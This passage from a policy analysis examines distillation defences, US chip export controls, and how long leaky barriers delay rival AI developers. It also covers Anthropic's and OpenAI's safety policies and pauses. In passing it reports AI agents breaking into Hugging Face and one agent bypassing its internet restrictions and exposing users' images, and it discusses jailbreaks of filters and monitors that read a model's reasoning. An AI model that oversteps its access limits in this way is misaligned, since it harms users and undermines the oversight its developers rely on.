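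If a rival's safeguards were as good as Anthropic's, the safety argument for stopping it would be much weaker, but the commercial loss would be the same. Anthropic's ban on developing competing models makes no exception for careful developers, and neither did the hidden limits on Fable 5. Those rules protect Anthropic's business whether or not they benefit the public. A company may protect its business, but it shouldn't count lost revenue as a danger to the public when it asks researchers to accept restrictions or governments to impose sanctions.

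The public benefit is clearest when the model trained on the outputs would be open-weight and have a dangerous skill. Slowing distillation can postpone the arrival of a comparable open model, which lengthens the time to substitute for every barrier around hosted models. In the earlier invented case, an open model arrives after 5 months. Suppose distillation defences delay it until 6 months. Filters that last 12 months then provide 6 months of delay instead of 5, but filters that fail after 2 months still provide only 2.

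Before releasing GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, Z.ai built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions to them from an American model not made by Anthropic. If that model's developer had protected it as well as Anthropic protected Fable 5, GLM-5.3 might have arrived later or been weaker at hacking. That would have given defenders more time to install fixes, but nobody has estimated how much more.

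Toner warned that defences aimed only at distillation could do net harm, for example if they took staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks that use the same models. She preferred measures that also help against other misuse, such as better monitoring and shared intelligence. Tracing a network of false accounts may expose either a distiller or a criminal, whereas rewriting answers to make them worse training data helps only against distillers.

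### The White House memorandum and what followed

On 23 April 2026, the day after Toner testified, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. Its main charge was that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' abilities on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios conceded that the resulting models did not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

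The government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It announced no sanctions, and The Next Web points out that the memorandum was a non-binding policy statement. In a passage quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that companies that build on distillation will be in a weaker position as detection improves. The Z.ai delay gives his argument some support. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten anyone.

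Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, including distillation (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). The security agencies' advisory followed in September. But by mid-October the government had not added any company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

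The argument for sanctions is that distillers have little to lose if they face only technical defences. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning individuals and resellers, and blocking whole companies only if they continue. Listed companies can rent computing abroad or form new subsidiaries within weeks, so the first step would only delay them. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. That is a lot to risk for a benefit that nobody has measured. Sanctions on resellers would carry less of that risk and would make access harder for several distillers at once.

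In November the government tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut such controls by giving Chinese models abilities their developers lack the computing power to produce alone. Anthropic replies that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips, so chip controls and safeguards against distillation strengthen each other. Because both are now tightening, it will be harder to tell which one delayed the next Chinese model.

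## Export controls on AI chips

A laboratory that trains on a better model's answers still needs computing power. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit how much Chinese developers can get. Unlike the other barriers, chip controls hold back a whole country, which has the money and engineers to build its own chip supply, and they slow harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones.

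### What the controls cover and how soon they bite

The best-known controls cover finished chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI processors, needs a licence to sell its better chips to China. A new restriction takes a long time to have an effect, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already own and run short only when they try to expand. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

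Controls on remote use can work much faster. If a Chinese developer rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre, the operator can cut off its access in a day.

The remaining controls slow down China's own chip industry. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. A ban on selling HBM starts to limit production when the buyer's stockpile runs out. A ban on advanced chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect. Existing factories keep running, but they can't move to finer and more efficient designs.

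Estimates by Epoch AI suggest that HBM is currently the tightest limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but that this will change. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold, because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. The equipment controls should therefore matter more as the memory controls weaken. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

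### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to catch those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest controls. In January 2026 the administration also loosened the chip controls and let Nvidia apply to sell China its H200 processor, one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

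Policy changed direction again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted as one.

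Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, though it exempts many American-owned buyers.

Congress may soon go further. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The central measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18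 months, though H200 sales could continue case by case, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. As of 5 December, none of the measures is law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### Chips that China makes, smuggles and rents

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were there. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent (3 to 12 percent across the range)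 of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger runs on Huawei's chips, so it shows what China can do with its own supply, but Chinese companies also have many American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind that figure, so the estimate is hard to check.

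Some of the evidence is public, however. Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imports were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much of this trade as Taiwan does. Many of the servers are ordinary ones that are legal to sell, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, that would be 220,000 chips, the equivalent of nearly seven Horingers.

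China also rents a large amount of computing abroad, which was mostly legal until November. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates that China is renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or twelve Horingers. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 was published three weeks before the new rule. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government began to map the rentals in August, after Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

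The government can cut off a customer's remote access to chips, but it can't recall a smuggled chip, although the chip will be out of date in a few years. Enforcement has also been uneven. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the story became a scandal.

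Stricter enforcement is already hurting other businesses, presumably including some customers with no connection to China. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver orders already placed there, and that banks had frozen loans for related projects.

### From fewer chips to a later date

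Because algorithms keep improving, a developer with less computing power can still reach the same capability, only later. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose the leader has *h* times as much computing as the follower, and algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year. The follower catches up with the leader's present result when algorithms are *h* times better, so *aᵗ* = *h*, and:

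delay in years = ln *h* / ln *a*

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing, the delay is ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years.

This assumes that the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones, and that the follower's computing power stays the same. If its computing power also grows threefold a year, that growth and the improvements together give the follower an 18-fold gain each year, and the delay falls to just under 10 months.

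The answer also depends on whose computing power one compares. The table applies the formula to several recent estimates. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries and also their leading laboratories, and the writer Dan Wang gives another national estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The threefold growth figure is invented.

| Comparison | US advantage | Delay if the follower's computing is fixed | Delay if it grows threefold a year |
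|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories (Parrack) | 3.5 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| Whole countries (Freedom Frequency) | 7 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| Whole countries (Parrack) | 9 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | 14 times | 18 months | 11 months |

The laboratory figure matters most for when a new model arrives, because no developer uses a whole country's chips. China could narrow that gap further by pooling its chips. Suppose the United States has nine times as many chips as China but divides them equally among five developers, while China gives half of its chips to one. Each American developer then has only 3.6 times as many chips as the Chinese one, and the delay falls from 15 months to under 9.

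Copying also shortens the delay. If distillation halved the computing that a Chinese laboratory needed, it would save ln 2 / ln 6 of a year, or nearly 5 months. Relying on smuggled chips lengthens the delay because they cost more. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300 chips costs $2.8 million on the black market. If the legal price were half that, a laboratory with a fixed budget would get half as many chips by smuggling and lose the 5 months it had saved.

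### Does the final training run need that many chips?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some evidence against the simplest version of this calculation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

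The whole Horinger site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, assuming each H100 equivalent performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Huawei's chips might work less efficiently, but even at half that speed the run would take ten weeks. A rented site just under the November threshold would need ten years.

A shortage of chips for the final training run probably isn't what keeps Chinese developers behind. But they also need chips to serve customers and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some of the work can't run in parallel.

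The length of the delay depends heavily on how quickly methods spread. A follower that immediately learns the leader's methods makes up a 3.5-fold handicap in 8 months. A follower that has to find its own improvements, and does so 1.9 times more slowly, gains about 2.6-fold a year instead of sixfold and needs 16 months. If Kaplan is right about how much algorithms matter, published papers, departing employees and spies could reduce the United States' lead as much as smuggled chips do.

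### The gap and the time gained

Most of the open models that trail by about 4 months on Epoch AI's general index are Chinese. In Freedom Frequency, Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months now that the United States is restricting both chips and distillation.

The time that the controls have gained is the difference between the present gap and the gap there would have been without them. Nobody can observe that second gap, so none of these figures measures the time gained. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind. If they would have been four months behind anyway, because they started later and had less money, the controls gained three months. If they would otherwise have been two months ahead, the controls gained nine.

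Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models don't show whether the controls work. Chinese models caught up quickly until January 2025, while the controls were getting stricter, and that spring RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would match American models within the year. Instead the gap grew again. The controls therefore seem ineffective or effective depending on which period is considered. Chip restrictions that take effect slowly could explain both trends, but so could a few good or bad model releases.

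Another method is to model how much computing power each side would have under different policies. Rhodium Group compared a lenient policy, in which Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, with strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and H200 sales. The last column below converts the difference into time using the sixfold formula.

| Year and growth of Chinese chip production | US advantage, lenient policy | US advantage, strict policy | Extra delay from strictness |
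|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 4 months |
| 2030, slow growth | 5 times | 17 times | 8 months |
| 2030, fast growth | 3 times | 5 times | 3 months |

This is the closest anyone has come to a counterfactual, but both policies keep some controls, so the table shows the value of stricter controls, not of the whole system. It also depends on the formula's assumptions, which may stop holding before 2030.

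The companies may know best how much a shortage sets them back. The Business Times reported in November, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses rented Nvidia chips entirely. Its next model might then arrive six months late. The loss in capability could be less than six months of progress, because a model that comes out after a year should be a bigger advance than one that comes out after six months. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, but doesn't say by how long. A company can still only guess what it would have achieved with more chips, and an anonymous source may want to influence policy.

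The November rule offers a better test. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that relied on rented chips with those that owned theirs, before and after the February deadline. If Moonshot fell several months behind its Chinese rivals, the rule would be the most likely reason. The crackdown on distillation complicates the comparison, but less so if it affects both groups equally.

Judging by these methods, strict enforcement seems likely to gain months rather than years of delay in the near future. The total delay since 2022 could be larger, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

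### Whether controls speed up the substitute

Critics of the controls, most prominently Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own chips sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. There is some evidence that China is shifting to its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

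Supporters reply that Huawei is too far behind for this to matter soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei much further behind. It calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese chips also have unreliable, poorly documented software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

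That preference also helps the critics' case, since it suggests that sales could keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. But Beijing has been trying to replace American chips regardless of the controls, so critics can blame the controls only for speeding up that effort. Supporters can also point out that controls on memory and equipment directly slow the development of Chinese substitutes, whether or not sales of finished chips are allowed.

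In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the benefit of strict export controls depends on whether they speed up Chinese chip production. If the critics are completely right, and production grows slowly under a lenient policy but fast under a strict one, the strict policy gains about 4 months in 2027 and nothing by 2030, when the American advantage is fivefold under either policy. If Chinese production grows at the same speed under both policies, the strict one gains between 3 and 8 months in 2030. The critics' objection is therefore a much stronger argument against controls meant to last for decades than against controls meant to protect the next two years.

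### Lost sales and retaliation

Tiahrt (2026) objects in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the measures in the defence bill would harm the American chip industry. At an assumed $25,000 each, 3 million H200s would bring in $75 billion, some of which would pay for research on better chips. How much Nvidia loses depends on whether it has other buyers. While customers elsewhere want more chips than it can make, it can sell them the chips it can't sell to China. If that demand fell, the controls would cost Nvidia much more.

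Export controls don't stop American hardware from helping Chinese companies abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a way to spread. Anyone can run an open-weight model on legally bought chips outside China, so the controls may delay the training of a Chinese model but do little to limit its use once its weights are released.

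China can also retaliate. Chow reports that Beijing called the measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains. China's control of key materials has already given it leverage. SemiAnalysis cites Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart shipments of those materials. Supporters of controls can argue that giving way invites more pressure, but this is convincing only if the United States has a stockpile of the materials or another supplier. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is that fear of retaliation keeps the US government from committing to either policy, and China continues building its own chips anyway.

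### What the lead is for

A government might want a lead in AI to win a race or to slow down safely, and the value of the controls depends on which goal it has. Many supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, expect AI systems to begin building their own successors, perhaps within months. They argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too.

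Parrack argues in detail for using the American lead in AI to proceed more cautiously. He puts that lead at only a few months in research but several years in computing. At equal capability, a laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as its rival could match the rival's research speed with about 29 percent of its chips and use the rest for safety work, security and customers. Slowing down might also lose a laboratory less time than it seems, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs and forced pauses caused by accidents with AI agents.

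Parrack acknowledges weak points in the plan. Theft of a model's weights could wipe out most of the lead overnight, so part of the time would have to go into securing them. China might also pool its chips while American companies did not.

No rule requires American developers to use the time this way. If they use their extra chips to go faster, the controls delay only the second country to build a dangerous system. That delay could matter a great deal for military power, but it wouldn't reduce the danger of an AI system escaping its developer's control, because the first dangerous system would arrive just as soon.

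## Whether AI companies judge leaky barriers by one standard

Anthropic supports chip controls even though people get round them by smuggling chips or renting data centres, and it sells models with filters that it expects some people to break. It defends both because they slow adversaries down. Yet in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that rivals would carry on anyway. Some chip sellers and developers of open models instead treat leaks as a sign that a restriction is pointless. These positions can be consistent if the barriers differ in whom they delay, who bears the burden, whether others join in, or how people use the time gained.

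### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

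When it announced the change, Anthropic added practical reasons. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the results of a long laboratory trial were ambiguous, and stronger models came out before such studies finished. Without clear evidence, the company had a weak case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for later models, such as security at RAND's level 5, might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have kept the promise by writing easier requirements, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

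Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it did so openly, before the hardest requirements applied. But a promise does little to restrain a company that can withdraw it shortly before it becomes hard to keep. The old policy was more useful while it was easy to follow. Anthropic says the policy helped push it to build its weapons classifiers, which it did at a reasonable cost.

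### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Version 3.0 still included some promises to delay, but they depended on competitors. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax safeguards after a rival's careless release. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger |
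| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic has a clear lead | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Every rival near the frontier has strong safety measures | Must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

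OpenAI can use its clause only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release and judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The promises also depend on evidence that is hard to get. If Anthropic had four serious rivals, each with an independent 70 percent chance of adopting strong safety measures, the chance that all four would do so is 24 percent, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. The company concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a rule applies.

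### Why a lone pause gains so little

A lone pause delays a dangerous capability only until the next developer reaches it:

delay = min(length of the pause, lead over the nearest developer that keeps going)

If a company leads by three months and pauses for six, the capability arrives three months later than it would have, and the company ends up three months behind. If the company has no lead, its pause doesn't delay the capability.

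Filters have the same kind of limit as a pause, because they stop delaying determined attackers once a substitute is available. The argument that rivals would catch up is therefore not enough to justify rejecting a pause while keeping the filters. Anthropic needs to identify another difference between the two, and there are at least two good candidates.

One defence of judging safeguards and pauses differently is that they delay different adversaries. Criminals looking for a hacking model without safeguards mostly have to wait for one they can download, and open models trail the most capable models by about 4 to 7 months. A pause loses its effect when the nearest large laboratory catches up, which might take weeks. This defence holds if the company's lead is that short, but the policy contains no estimate of the lead.

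The barriers also differ in how much they burden the company. Anthropic's newest weapons filters add about 1 percent to its computing costs and still stop casual misusers after experts have broken them. A six-month pause could lose the company customers, staff and its place among the leaders, and perhaps achieve a delay of only a few weeks. That is a good reason for a company not to promise long pauses unless others do too.

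It is a weaker reason not to promise short pauses, because both companies have since slowed down on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run on hold. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest danger rating in its framework.

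OpenAI used the time to isolate the systems that run code written by models, cut more of them off from the internet, and extend its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" but did not say how many weeks it had lost relative to its rivals.

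OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models again in September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of a new model's training by six weeks, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic said no accident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pause followed several accidents, including one in which an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and exposed users' images.

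So a company can, at least sometimes, pause alone for a few weeks without falling too far behind its competitors. It could promise to do this after any serious accident, for a fixed period and with a published list of repairs. If it thinks even that would be futile, it should show how far it fell behind the last time it paused.

### Slowing down together

Both companies say they would support a slowdown if others joined. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Philstar, 2026). This would require several leading companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify.

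The next month 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (Willison). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Staff of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is that each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed.

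The formula supports this distinction between acting alone and acting together. A pause by every American developer could last as long as the American lead over China, which Dan Wang puts at six to nine months, while one American company's lead over another may be only a few weeks. The formula also gives Anthropic a consistent reason to support chip controls while refusing to pause alone, since the controls could lengthen the time available for a joint pause.

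A company that relies on this defence should be working to make a joint pause possible. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who builds superintelligence because they cannot stop others has an even greater duty "to change the circumstances". On 30 November Amodei published a long essay calling for a law to slow frontier AI. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. 凤凰网 notes that their plan was less detailed than Amodei's and did not mention government.

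Pachocki had already suggested basing such a limit on a model's loss, its average error per token when predicting text. The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

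In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), David Manheim points out that the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,450, the losses per token are 0.77 and 0.69, and only the second model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but each company also tests its models on its own private code.

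Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a more serious objection on 4 December. He argued that if an agreement limited only the loss, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

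Kaplan judges a leaky barrier by where people end up when they get around it. This is a sensible test, and Anthropic should also apply it to chip controls and strict filters, since both may make substitutes arrive sooner. Kaplan also wrote about placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's two essays contain no outside check. Until someone can verify a joint limit, a company gives up very little by promising to slow down with the others.

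### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

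The signatories, who disagree about much else, include safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Geoffrey Irving, who defended leaky filters when he was AISI's chief scientist, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, both signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They also report that Anthropic's share sale raised over $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion. Sums like these give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to keep going, whatever its other reasons.

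The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is only partly fair. The company announced the February change and explained it at length. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 change, in which Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard and called the revision minor. The charge of racing is harder to answer. Anthropic would presumably reply that others would build the technology anyway and less carefully, but that defense again depends on whether Anthropic is working hard for a joint limit. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A full public list of the company's positions on each bill and the amendments it requested would help settle that.

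Anthropic had answered a similar attack in September, when a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its comparison with other companies may be accurate, but the researcher was complaining about the danger itself, and a company with the best safeguards in the industry can still be unsafe.

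### "Other models can already do this"

When the government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn over a jailbreak, Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed". But if other models can do the same work, the filter was not protecting much by blocking it.

Anthropic can accept this and still defend the filter, because a leak may expose only a small part of what the filter blocks. Suppose a filter blocks 100 kinds of hacking task and other models can already do 70 of them. A jailbreak that unlocks three of those 70 gives attackers nothing new, and the filter still blocks the 30 that other models can't do. But blocking the 70 turns away customers and does little to stop determined attackers, so Anthropic needs another reason to do it, such as stopping casual misusers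 or keeping a safety margin. The defence also depends on how much of the blocked work was unavailable elsewhere, and Anthropic's statement about the order contains no estimate of that.

Anthropic later loosened its blocks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions over computer security. If the company removed blocks on help that people could get anywhere, it was applying its own argument consistently. If it removed them mainly to please customers, it may have weakened a useful barrier. Anthropic could show which by publishing the kinds of questions that the old models refused and the new ones answer, and whether rivals' models answer them too.

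OpenAI, by contrast, was strengthening its safeguards. *Path to Astra* explains that the company had just given Astra the Critical rating for hacking, and OpenAI warned customers that the stronger safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. This is also consistent with a single standard, since a filter protects more when the model behind it can do things that other models cannot.

OpenAI's clause on careless rivals deals with the problem fairly well. The company may lower its safeguards only where that would not meaningfully increase the risk, meaning the rival's release has left them providing little protection. If the rival later improves its filters, OpenAI should have to raise its safeguards again, because it has promised to stay more protective.

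The clause is weaker when several companies follow the same rule. Suppose five developers each lower their safeguards after the same careless release, and each change raises the chance of a serious attack by one percentage point. Each developer could call its own change too small to matter, but together they would add about five points. An independent body could prevent this by judging the combined effect before any of the developers acted.

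Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a useful rule for arguments of this kind. If the company thought that AI in general posed a high risk, and went ahead partly because others would, it had to publish how it compared with its competitors, what good its continued work did, and what it had done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, had to approve the decision. Anthropic also had to admit when a model was dangerous in absolute terms, even if it added little to the danger from other companies' models, which made it harder to present a model as safe because it was no worse than the others.

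### Leaks as a reason to drop restrictions

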